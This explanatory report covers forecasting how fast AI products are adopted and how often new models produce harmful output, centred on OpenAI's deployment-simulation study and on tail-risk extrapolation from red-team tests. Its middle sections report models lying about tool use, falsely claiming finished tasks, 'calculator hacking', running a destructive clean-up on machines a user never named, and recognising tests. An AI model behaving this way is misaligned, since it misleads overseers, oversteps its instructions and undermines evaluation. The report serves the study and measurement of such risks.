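OpenAI had one piece of direct evidence, a trial with about 50 friends and family members. Fedus recalls that roughly 10% of them used the prototype every day. At the time the team mainly noticed how little the others used it, and only later saw the daily users as a sign that people would keep using it. Five daily users out of 50 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The trial also measured only how much people use a product once they have it, not how many people will try it or how quickly existing users will move to a newer model.

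### First use of AI

Even for ChatGPT, the best-known launch in the field, estimates of how long it took to reach 100 million users range from two months to about a year, depending on who counted and how. Fortune (2025) and many other outlets report that it had 100 million monthly users two months after its release, a number AI Impacts traced to the web-traffic company Similarweb. The Verge gives more than 30 million for the same date. OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard counted people who logged in during a given week. They report just over 100 million after one year and almost 350 million after two, in a passage quoted by Lenz, an automated fact-checking site.

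The number of logged-in weekly ChatGPT users grew about 3.5-fold in the product's second year. Growth then slowed, but the number still rose a little less than threefold over the next 21 months, to the one billion that OpenAI confirmed in August 2026.

Short bursts of growth can badly mislead forecasters. In April 2025 Altman said on stage that about 10% of the world, or roughly 800 million people, used OpenAI's systems "a lot", and the interviewer revealed that Altman had privately described the user base as doubling within weeks. Fortune linked the surge to a run of new releases. A planner who expected one more doubling would have prepared for 1.6 billion users by that summer, but ChatGPT was only reaching its first billion weekly users more than a year later.

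User counts come mostly from the companies that benefit from them. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures uptake by estimating how much of a large body of text people wrote with AI, without judging individual documents. The method produces some false positives, which the researchers gauged on text from before ChatGPT. For complaints to an American financial regulator from that period, it estimated an AI-assisted share of 1.5%.

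| Type of text | AI-assisted share after the first surge | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer financial complaints | 15.3% (August 2023) | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Company press releases on Newswire | 24.3% (December 2023) | 23.8% (September 2024) |
| United Nations press releases | 10.1% (third quarter of 2023) | 13.7% (third quarter of 2024) |

AI-assisted writing in complaints and company press releases stayed rare for three or four months after ChatGPT's launch, then rose steeply and levelled off within the year. The UN series levelled off less, and still grew by more than a third in its last year. A forecaster in August 2023 who extended the recent trend for complaints in a straight line would have predicted that nearly half of complaint text would be AI-assisted a year later. Liang and colleagues consider the early levelling-off a departure from traditional diffusion models,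 which they describe as predicting continuous and gradual growth. But the Bass diffusion model also predicts levelling off once few potential adopters remain, so it is more surprising that growth levelled off when less than a quarter of the text was AI-assisted.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the plateau may have occurred because most people willing to write with AI were already doing so, or because newer models write in a way that the study's method can't distinguish from human prose. Simple saturation is harder to believe because ChatGPT's weekly users more than tripled between November 2023 and November 2024, though many of the new users may have lived outside the United States or wanted help with something other than complaints and press releases. So while the plateau is good evidence about those kinds of text up to 2024, it only weakly suggests that first use of AI had stopped growing.

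Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, argue that language models spread without the slow start seen in earlier technologies, a pattern they call "hyper-growth". They fitted a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped formula in which the level at time t is

**L(t) = A·e^(−B·e^(−Ct))**

A is the curve's ceiling, B sets when its steep part comes, and C is the speed of growth. For language models, B was 0.927 and C was 1.31, and uptake rose earlier than it did for mobile phones, personal computers and electric cars.

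However, Occhini and colleagues measured growth in the number of people who speak a language with at least one openly available conversational model. When a developer releases a model trained in a hundred languages, all speakers of those languages count as covered that day, even if none of them uses it. Occhini and colleagues also rescaled time for each technology, setting zero at the middle of the period they observed. With their values for B and C, coverage is about 3% of its ceiling one standard deviation of time before the midpoint and 40% at the midpoint, which looks much like an ordinary slow start. Their evidence for hyper-growth is therefore about how fast developers supplied models. Liang and colleagues report that the use of AI for writing had a slow start of several months.

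### A consumer agent: Meta's Muse

Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September 2026, is an early example of uptake for a newer kind of product, a personal agent that shops, keeps a calendar and deals with email for its user. About six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that it had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada, the only countries where it was available. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reported that around a quarter of them used it daily, which Zuckerberg said was more than twice the level at which Threads had started.

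Threads had gathered sign-ups far more quickly, so Muse attracted fewer people but kept a larger share of them. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* cites figures from the analytics company Sensor Tower that also show high retention, with 23% of Muse's users still active after 14 days, against an average of 16% for rivals including ChatGPT and Claude. However, people who try a new agent in its first weeks are probably keener than those who come later. The Gartner analyst Eric Schmitt also told Marketing Brew that it was too soon to know how widely consumers would take to shopping through agents.

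Muse also costs Meta much more to run than its other services, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, so slower growth may suit the company for now. Zuckerberg said Meta was building the capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management suggested that Muse could have a billion users in less than two years. To grow a hundredfold in two years, Muse would have to double its users every 3.6 months. ChatGPT took more than three and a half years to reach a billion weekly users. Munster's forecast is not absurd, because Meta can offer Muse to everyone who already uses Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, but nobody could score it without a definition of "users".

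### Switching from one model to the next

People who already use AI can switch models in an afternoon, and uptake of an individual model rises and falls much faster than uptake of AI as a whole. Scientific papers provide a long record of this because they usually name the model used. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026), Trišović tracked 62 language models across more than 108,000 papers that cite them. She used a smaller language model to separate papers that had used a model in their research from those that only mentioned it.

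The number of papers using a typical model rose to a peak and then fell. New adoptions in the Bass model follow the same pattern, but Trišović thinks the fall here is most likely due to scientists switching to newer models. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after 4.0 years, those from 2021 after 2.9 and those from 2023 after 1.5. For each later year of release, the time to the peak was 27% shorter, and the time that use stayed above half its peak was 23% shorter. A model's size, its design and whether its weights were public added little to the prediction once Trišović accounted for the release year.

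Some of this acceleration could come from how the models were selected. Trišović excluded any model whose use was still rising at the end of 2025, so the recent models in the sample are those that peaked quickly. Requiring a longer record for each model weakened the trend only modestly, which suggests that it is real. The estimate for 2023 is the least reliable, because models from that year had at most three yearly counts each, and the type of curve Trišović fitted passes exactly through any three points.

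Software teams switch far more quickly. In November 2026, Vercel, which sells developers a gateway to many companies' models, put the half-life of a model at about six weeks (Cawley, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, 2026). Use peaked within a month of release. More than half of requests went to models less than two months old, up from under three in ten (Clubic, *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*). Of the teams that left a model, four in five chose a newer one and six in ten switched to a different company's model.

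Vercel also found that three-quarters of the teams using a model had moved to another within a month of its peak. At that rate the number of teams would halve about every two weeks, three times as fast as the headline figure. Both figures could be right if the teams that leave first are mostly light users, because requests would then fall more slowly than the number of teams. A capacity planner would want the half-life based on requests, while an abuse team would want the one based on teams because it deals with accounts.

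Clubic warns that Vercel's customers are not the whole market and that the gateway exists to make switching easy. Vercel also has a commercial interest in the finding, because a company that expects to change models every few weeks has more reason to buy a gateway. In *The AI Colander*, Tunguz, an investor, puts the share of customers a model keeps until the fifth month between high single digits and about 40%. A six-week half-life would leave about 8% after five months, at the bottom of that range. A six-week half-life is therefore probably close to the fastest turnover a forecaster should expect, and too short for ordinary consumers.

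Some users switch models only because the company retires the old one. Anthropic switched off Claude Opus 4.1 less than a year after releasing it, and its customers get 60 days' notice of such retirements, according to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026). OpenAI misjudged how its users would react when it first tried to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Developers may have been leaving old models within weeks, but a vocal group of ChatGPT users evidently wanted to keep theirs. After the backlash, OpenAI reversed the decision and waited another six months, until February 2026, to retire the model.

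Past launches on the gateway are only a loose guide to the next one. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launched two days apart at the same price. Over the first 12 days, Astra accounted for 7.7% of spending on the gateway and Fable 5.1 for 3.7%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. A forecast for either model based on the other would have been off by about a factor of two.

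The record for fast adoption rose by a similar factor that month. Before then, no model had reached 7% of the gateway's paying teams in its first 24 hours. Jev, a specialised model that makes structured decisions inside software instead of writing free text, reached almost 13%. A planner who treated the previous record as a ceiling would have underestimated the uptake of a product that few people outside the industry had heard of.

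Cheap models can spread quickly too. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, was among the gateway's most-used models two weeks after its release, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026). Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 13% in April to 56% in August, though they accounted for only 14% of spending. Price can also lead users to cut back on a strong model. Nine in ten teams that used Claude Fable 5 used it less in August, and many of them moved to Anthropic's Opus 5, which was about half the price. A launch forecast that ignores the developer's next release may therefore be out of date within two months.

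### Depth of use at work

Many organisations use AI, but much of that use is limited. AI Central reports that roughly two-thirds of organisations run generative AI models in production. That figure includes both firms with one customer-service bot and firms that have rebuilt their software around AI. The Ramp data show that these firms also differ greatly in how much they spend.

The same gap appears among scientists. In a survey that Trišović cites, 81% of researchers said they used language models in their work. Other studies in the same review estimated that up to 17.5% of writing in computer science was AI-assisted, the highest share of any discipline, and found signs of AI in at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. These figures are not directly comparable, because the studies' dates and methods differ and a researcher may use AI for code but never for prose. Still,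 a forecaster who used the 81% to measure how much work was done with AI would greatly overestimate it.

Liang and colleagues also found large differences between firms. Across all LinkedIn job postings, 3% to 4% of vacancies contained AI-assisted text. Among small firms, the share of text was between 5% and 10%, and it reached 15% for some types of job at small firms founded after 2015. Firms founded before 1980 mostly stayed below 5%. Large employers post many vacancies and can reuse old advertisements, which may explain part of the difference. These figures end in October 2023, so they indicate which firms adopt AI first but not the current level of use.

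How deeply people use AI at work also depends on how much use the supplier can serve. Sulman Choudhry, ChatGPT's engineering lead, told The Verge that limits on scaling often left a significant gap between what the technology could do and what people could use. A forecast of workplace use based only on demand would miss these limits, particularly for agents, which use many tokens.

### Outside estimates checked against a leak

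Almost all the numbers for commercial AI come from the companies themselves, so outsiders' estimates that are later checked are valuable. In June 2024, soon after reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $3.4 billion, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated how many people subscribed to each OpenAI product. Three months later, The Information reported on a leaked email in which OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, claimed more than 10 million subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the main consumer plan, and another million on more expensive plans. FutureSearch's *OpenAI's Financials* compares its estimates with Lightcap's figures.

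| Quantity | FutureSearch's estimate, June 2024 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus subscribers | 7.7 million | More than 10 million in September |
| ChatGPT Teams subscribers | 900,000 | Probably about 100,000 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise subscribers | 1.2 million | Uncertain, probably lower |
| Annual rate of API revenue | About $500 million | Consistent with later disclosures |

FutureSearch calls its estimate of 7.7 million Plus subscribers accurate, but the leaked data include no figure for June. The estimate was exactly right only if subscriptions grew by about 9% a month over the summer. It was 11% too low if they grew by 5% a month, and 17% too high if they grew by 15%. Either error would be small for a private company's subscriber count. FutureSearch's estimate of API revenue was more accurate than The Information's report of a $1 billion annual rate as of March.

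FutureSearch's estimates for workplace plans were much worse. Its June estimate for Teams and Enterprise together was 2.1 million, about twice the number Lightcap gave for all the higher-priced plans in September. Its estimate for Teams alone was roughly nine times too high, compared with a figure of 100,000 that is FutureSearch's own later estimate, not a leaked count. FutureSearch also scored its own work, and it was estimating current numbers, which should be easier than forecasting a launch.

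FutureSearch estimated Plus subscriptions by comparing ChatGPT with other viral consumer apps, a comparison that OpenAI's staff had overlooked in 2022. It blames the Teams error on faulty benchmarks and on neglecting product details that suggested slower adoption. A person can subscribe to Plus in a minute, while a company may first need a budget, a security review and an administrator to set up the accounts.

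## Can past conversations predict how often a new model will produce harmful output?

An uptake forecast estimates how many people will use a new model. To forecast misuse, a developer must also estimate how often the model will give harmful help. Developers can base that estimate on records of what people asked the previous model, which outsiders lack. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used these records at OpenAI in a method they call deployment simulation. They had new models answer old ChatGPT conversations, counted the bad replies, and compared the counts with what happened after release.

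OpenAI's older "Challenging Prompts" tests use real conversations that it selected because earlier models had misbehaved in them, so models fail far more often on these tests than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts, while graders flagged only 0.063% of its replies to real users as harassment. To predict the second rate from the first, a forecaster has to study how the two were related in past models.

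### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps.

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model, which is the one awaiting release, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
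4. The researchers fix the instructions for the graders, which are AI models that label each reply, and record the share of replies in each category as the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

If the candidate writes 200,000 replies and the graders flag 24 of them for helping with a crime, the forecast is 12 per 100,000. The candidate writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation can't show how a user would react to a refusal. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. This finding may apply more to ordinary users than to people trying to get around safeguards, whose next message depends on how the last one failed.

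Replayed conversations also have the advantage of looking real. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with users, which would make the forecast too low. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the material from conventional tests.

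### The releases and the categories

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For each of the last three, it used conversations with an earlier model to forecast how often 20 categories of misbehaviour would occur, which gives 60 pairs of forecast and outcome.

Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but for GPT-5.4 they publicly registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April predictions, which the team filed when the model was already in use. Someone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March predictions.

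Nine of the 20 categories cover things the model does without a user asking, mostly deception, so they don't count as misuse. They include inventing tool results, falsely claiming to have finished a task, and "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic in its browser tool but acts as though it had run a search.

The other eleven categories cover disallowed content, but even these vary in how closely they relate to misuse. Two of them, violent and non-violent wrongdoing, count replies that comply with requests about crimes, which is close to misuse in the strict sense. Extremism, hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors often involve a user who intends to harm someone. In the categories for self-harm, delusional beliefs and emotional dependence, the person at risk is usually the user. The remaining two, sexual content and graphic violence, can break OpenAI's rules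 without hurting anyone.

### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. Williams and colleagues predicted this for disallowed content by comparing simulated rates for the old and new models, so that errors common to both would cancel out. Across all categories, when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time. The Challenging Prompts cover only nine categories, all disallowed content. There were 13 changes of at least that size in those nine categories, and the simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the prompts.

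Three of the prompts' six errors were ties. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts showed no difference between models at any of the three releases, and the study counts each tie as a miss. Counting them is reasonable, because a test that every model passes is useless as a warning, but the gap is much smaller without them. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven.

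The restriction to large changes also matters because nobody knows before release which changes will be large. Across all 27 changes in the nine categories, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* presents the 92% in its key points as a general success rate, but it applies only to large changes.

Among the large changes, the simulation got the direction wrong once. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. Even when the direction was right, the predicted size of a change could be far from the real one. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, harassment rose by a factor of 1.4 in simulation and 2.2 in reality.

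### The forecast that nothing will change

Simulated rates can also serve directly as forecasts. Across the 60 pairs, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

A method that needs much less computation is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this naive forecast, but the GPT-5.4 results did not support it. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for six categories related to misuse and three related to deception.

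| Category | Naive forecast (GPT-5.2's rate) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
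| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast with

**score = −[a ln f + (1 − a) ln(1 − f)]**

where f is the forecast share of bad replies and a is the actual share. A lower score is better, and the best possible forecast is f = a. They then tested whether the difference between the methods could be chance, by swapping the two scores within categories in every possible combination. In 66% of the combinations the simulation did at least as well as it really had (p = 0.66), so there is no sign of an advantage.

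This score gives most of the weight to common misbehaviour. Relative to a perfect forecast, the simulation's 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts worsened its score about 40 times as much as its 3.5-fold error on extremism. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, but would have been much further behind if lying about tools were excluded. Correcting a single data-entry error also raised the test's p-value from 0.20, in the April analysis, to 0.66. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

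On the eleven disallowed-content categories alone, the published scores come out almost level. The simulation was better in seven of them and slightly worse in total, mainly because of harassment. A manager staffing an abuse team might simply have added up the eleven rates. The simulation would have led that manager to expect 222 flags per 100,000 replies and the naive forecast 242, while the actual total was 312. (The same reply can get flags in several categories.)

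The correlation of 0.91 is also less impressive than it looks. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate well with the outcome. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the naive forecast, and both have a median error of about 1.5.

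Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than the naive forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Grouping the categories this way partly determines the result, because a forecast of no change is always off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and always by less in the second. Still, a developer has more to lose from missing a large change than from a small error in a stable rate. The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools almost exactly, while the naive forecast missed that it would more than triple.

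Williams and colleagues think their replay has a fixed bias that hurts its accuracy most where rates change little. A forecaster could reduce such a bias by combining the two methods, multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's simulated rate. For harassment, that gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the simulation's 36.5. Over the nine categories with both simulated rates, the average error (as a geometric mean) would have been a factor of about 1.4, against 1.5 for the simulation and 1.6 for the naive forecast. Nine categories from a single release are too few to prove that the correction works, but it takes little effort to apply.

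### Imperfect replay and changed traffic

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, with a predicted rate of 1.7 and an observed rate of 35.2. The simulation was wrong by a factor of 21, whereas using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 3. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

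To find the cause, they also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release. This divides the error into two parts:

**forecast / actual rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / actual rate)**

Both rates on the right-hand side that involve conversations come from simulation. The first fraction compares results on old and new conversations, using the same model and simulator, so it measures distribution shift, the difference between the requests in the test and those the model receives in use. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of traffic, so it measures how faithful the replay is. The parts can have opposite effects and partly cancel out.

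Imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the replay must account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the replay was imperfect mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since changed this.

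That is encouraging, since engineers can fix a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released within a few months of each other, which kept the change in traffic small. The study therefore doesn't show whether past conversations can predict how often a model will produce harmful output if it attracts new kinds of requests.

Traffic also varies while a model stays the same. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between neighbouring releases, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. The conversations used for the GPT-5.4 forecast ended on 31 January, and the measurement began on 12 March. Williams and colleagues now think it would have been better to use only the most recent conversations.

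Chance can also distort forecasts for the rarest categories. If the simulation replayed about 200,000 conversations, its extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 came from two or three flagged replies. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

The audit for unknown problems has succeeded once, in a retrospective test. It would have revealed calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 replies before users encountered it. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies found nothing new. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new type of misaligned behaviour occurred at a rate of 0.003% or more, assuming the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times. They looked only for new misbehaviour by the model, so the result does not rule out a new form of misuse.

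### Bad replies and actual harm

The rate of bad replies in a misuse category is the product of two factors from the basic misuse calculation: the share of messages that seek harmful help and the share of those that the model complies with. A rate of 12 per 100,000 could mean that 120 messages sought harmful help and the model complied with a tenth of them, or that 24 did and it complied with half. Replay keeps the first factor at its old value and estimates only the second. If a more capable model attracts more people who mean harm, the forecast will be too low even if replay estimates the second factor perfectly.

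A rate also doesn't measure volume. Non-violent wrongdoing fell from 13.3 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, a drop of 14%. A 17% rise in the total number of replies would have cancelled that drop, and ChatGPT's use was growing. A company staffing an abuse team therefore still needs an uptake forecast to estimate the number of harmful replies. That estimate still wouldn't give the number of people involved, since one persistent user can account for a hundred harmful replies.

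OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, explains that the forecast rates describe the model alone. OpenAI expects the rates in actual use to be lower because it has further safeguards around the model, such as filters that can block a bad reply before it reaches the user.

Graders also make mistakes. GPT-5.5 scored worse than GPT-5.4 on the Challenging Prompts for hate, and OpenAI traced this to requests to translate hateful text, though its rules allow such translations. A grader that looks at one reply can also miss the harm when someone combines several harmless-looking answers. OpenAI therefore runs separate systems that look for patterns across conversations, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

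A harmful reply may be of little help even to someone who acts on it. The graders count any answer that breaks the rules as a violation, whether it is vague or usable. A more capable model could therefore break the rules as often as its predecessor and still do more damage, because its answers provide more uplift, meaning they improve more on what people could do with the tools they already had. Within these limits, the rates are useful for comparing successive models on the same requests.

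### The traffic that the study leaves out

Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, the API, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, chats by OpenAI employees, and conversations with attached files. They also excluded temporary chats and all users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They describe their estimates as most representative of the remaining traffic.

These gaps are a serious problem for estimating misuse. Someone who wants to write malware or run a large-scale fraud has good reason to use a coding agent or the API, which can send thousands of requests automatically. A careful criminal would presumably also use temporary chats or opt out of data sharing, so consumer chats may understate misuse. Leaving out business accounts could have the opposite effect, since employees whose company can see the account have more reason to behave. The net bias is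 unknown, so a rate from consumer chats is not a reliable estimate for a whole release. None of the 20 categories is specific to cyberattacks or to biological or chemical weapons, both of which OpenAI treated as high-risk areas for the GPT-5.6 models it released in July 2026.

Coding agents are also much harder to replay. An agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. They then showed a third model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose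 the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The experiment used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. It is good evidence that developers can replay agents' work realistically. The sessions could show how often an agent oversteps its instructions, but they contain almost no evidence of how often an outsider would try to use it for crime, because the requests came from people doing their jobs.

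### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't see OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised conversations. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new replies to 100,000 of these conversations.

Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from OpenAI's own recent, private conversations, but they were still informative. Their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the private data. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, an error of 2.44 would mean a forecast of about 4 or 24. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

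The graders normally read the model's private reasoning to judge deception, but outsiders can't read it. Without it, the average error in the deception categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be chance. The graders don't need the private reasoning to judge disallowed content, so an outside auditor loses less accuracy in the categories relevant to misuse.

A government institute could use the same public WildChat conversations to compare models from several companies, which is rarely possible with private logs. But those conversations came from ChatGPT's models, and the researchers checked the forecasts only against ChatGPT's traffic. WildChat may work less well for forecasting other companies' models, and it will become outdated as people find new uses for AI.

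### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since published some of these forecasts at release, so their accuracy can be checked. The GPT-5.5 card of April 2026 predicted that about 56 in 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned that its biases can sometimes be significant. The GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 gave a corresponding figure of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family.

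Most of this more than sixfold drop probably comes from changes in how OpenAI simulates and measures violations, since it found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way. OpenAI says those changes also prevented a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts, and it promised to make such checks a priority in future cards.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall as for GPT-5.5. It expected 40% more disallowed sexual content and roughly 40% fewer bad replies about mental health. These were the only two statistically significant predicted changes, using a 10% significance level for each category without adjusting for the number of categories. Testing ten unchanged categories this way would produce about one false positive on average.

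The GPT-5.6 card also gives a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Both figures come from comparing simulated GPT-5.5 replies with its real replies in the same conversations. They measure only how faithful the replay is and exclude error from changed traffic, so they can't show how accurate the forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol were. OpenAI did roughly check a forecast about use by its own staff. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 in coding work, and OpenAI reports increases of similar size from monitoring real internal use. In these cases the model itself went beyond what the user had asked, for example by running a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines that the user had not named.

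OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published a simulation that was less about misuse than its earlier ones. The model safety section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies on challenging prompts. It doesn't forecast disallowed content in ordinary ChatGPT use or score the GPT-5.6 forecasts. The simulation is in the alignment section and covers 54,218 internal coding tasks, on which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73.

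Astra also seemed to recognise the simulation more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, so the improvement does not depend on the tasks where it did. However, a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The more likely this is, the less a low rate in simulation tells us about how the model will behave with real users.

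## Can small tests predict failures that appear only at very large scale?

Replaying past conversations can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a popular model may handle billions of requests. If a model gives no harmful replies in a smaller test of 1,000 requests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate about 5% of such tests would find no harmful replies (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Over a billion requests, that rate would produce three million harmful replies.

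A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety when the failures are rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for how much weaker. Suppose a model's rate of harmful replies is either 1% or half that, and both seem equally likely before the test. If 520 requests bring no harmful reply, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the choice is between 0.1% and half that, it falls only to 44%. Once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, and the alternative is still half that, even 100,000 requests without a harmful reply can't halve the odds in favour of the higher rate.

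### The probability behind each reply

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Anthropic, gets more information from each test request by measuring how close the model came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. The study therefore measures each request's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a randomly sampled reply shows the harmful behaviour.

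Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that testing one reply per request can miss harmful answers. They sent 313 harmful requests to several open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each.

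Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest p. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the highest p among n requests. They first convert each p into a score:

**ψ = −log(−log p)**

All logarithms in the formulas here are natural. ψ rises with p. For example, ψ is −1.8 when p is 0.24% and −0.9 when p is 8.5%. The probabilities in the study spanned tens of orders of magnitude, and ψ puts them on a scale where the highest values tend to follow a straight line.

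### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare extremes. For a broad class of distributions, it implies that the share of requests scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), falls roughly exponentially once ψ is high:

**log S(ψ) = aψ + b**

Here a is negative. Let Q be the score that one request in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest score to expect among n requests. Then S(Q) = 1/n, so

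**log(1/n) = aQ + b**

and, since log(1/n) = −log n,

**Q = −(log n + b)/a**

Each tenfold increase in n therefore raises the expected top score by the same amount. The original study prints the last formula with the sign of b reversed. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a later analysis of the method, gives the correct formula.

Suppose that the highest p is about 0.24% in 100 requests and about 1.1% in 1,000. The score rises from −1.8 to −1.5, or by 0.3 for a tenfold increase in requests. Reaching 100,000 requests takes two more tenfold increases, so the line predicts a score of −0.9 and a p of about 8.5%. The formula gives the same answer with a = −7.68 and b = −18.42. With the sign of b reversed, it would give 98%.

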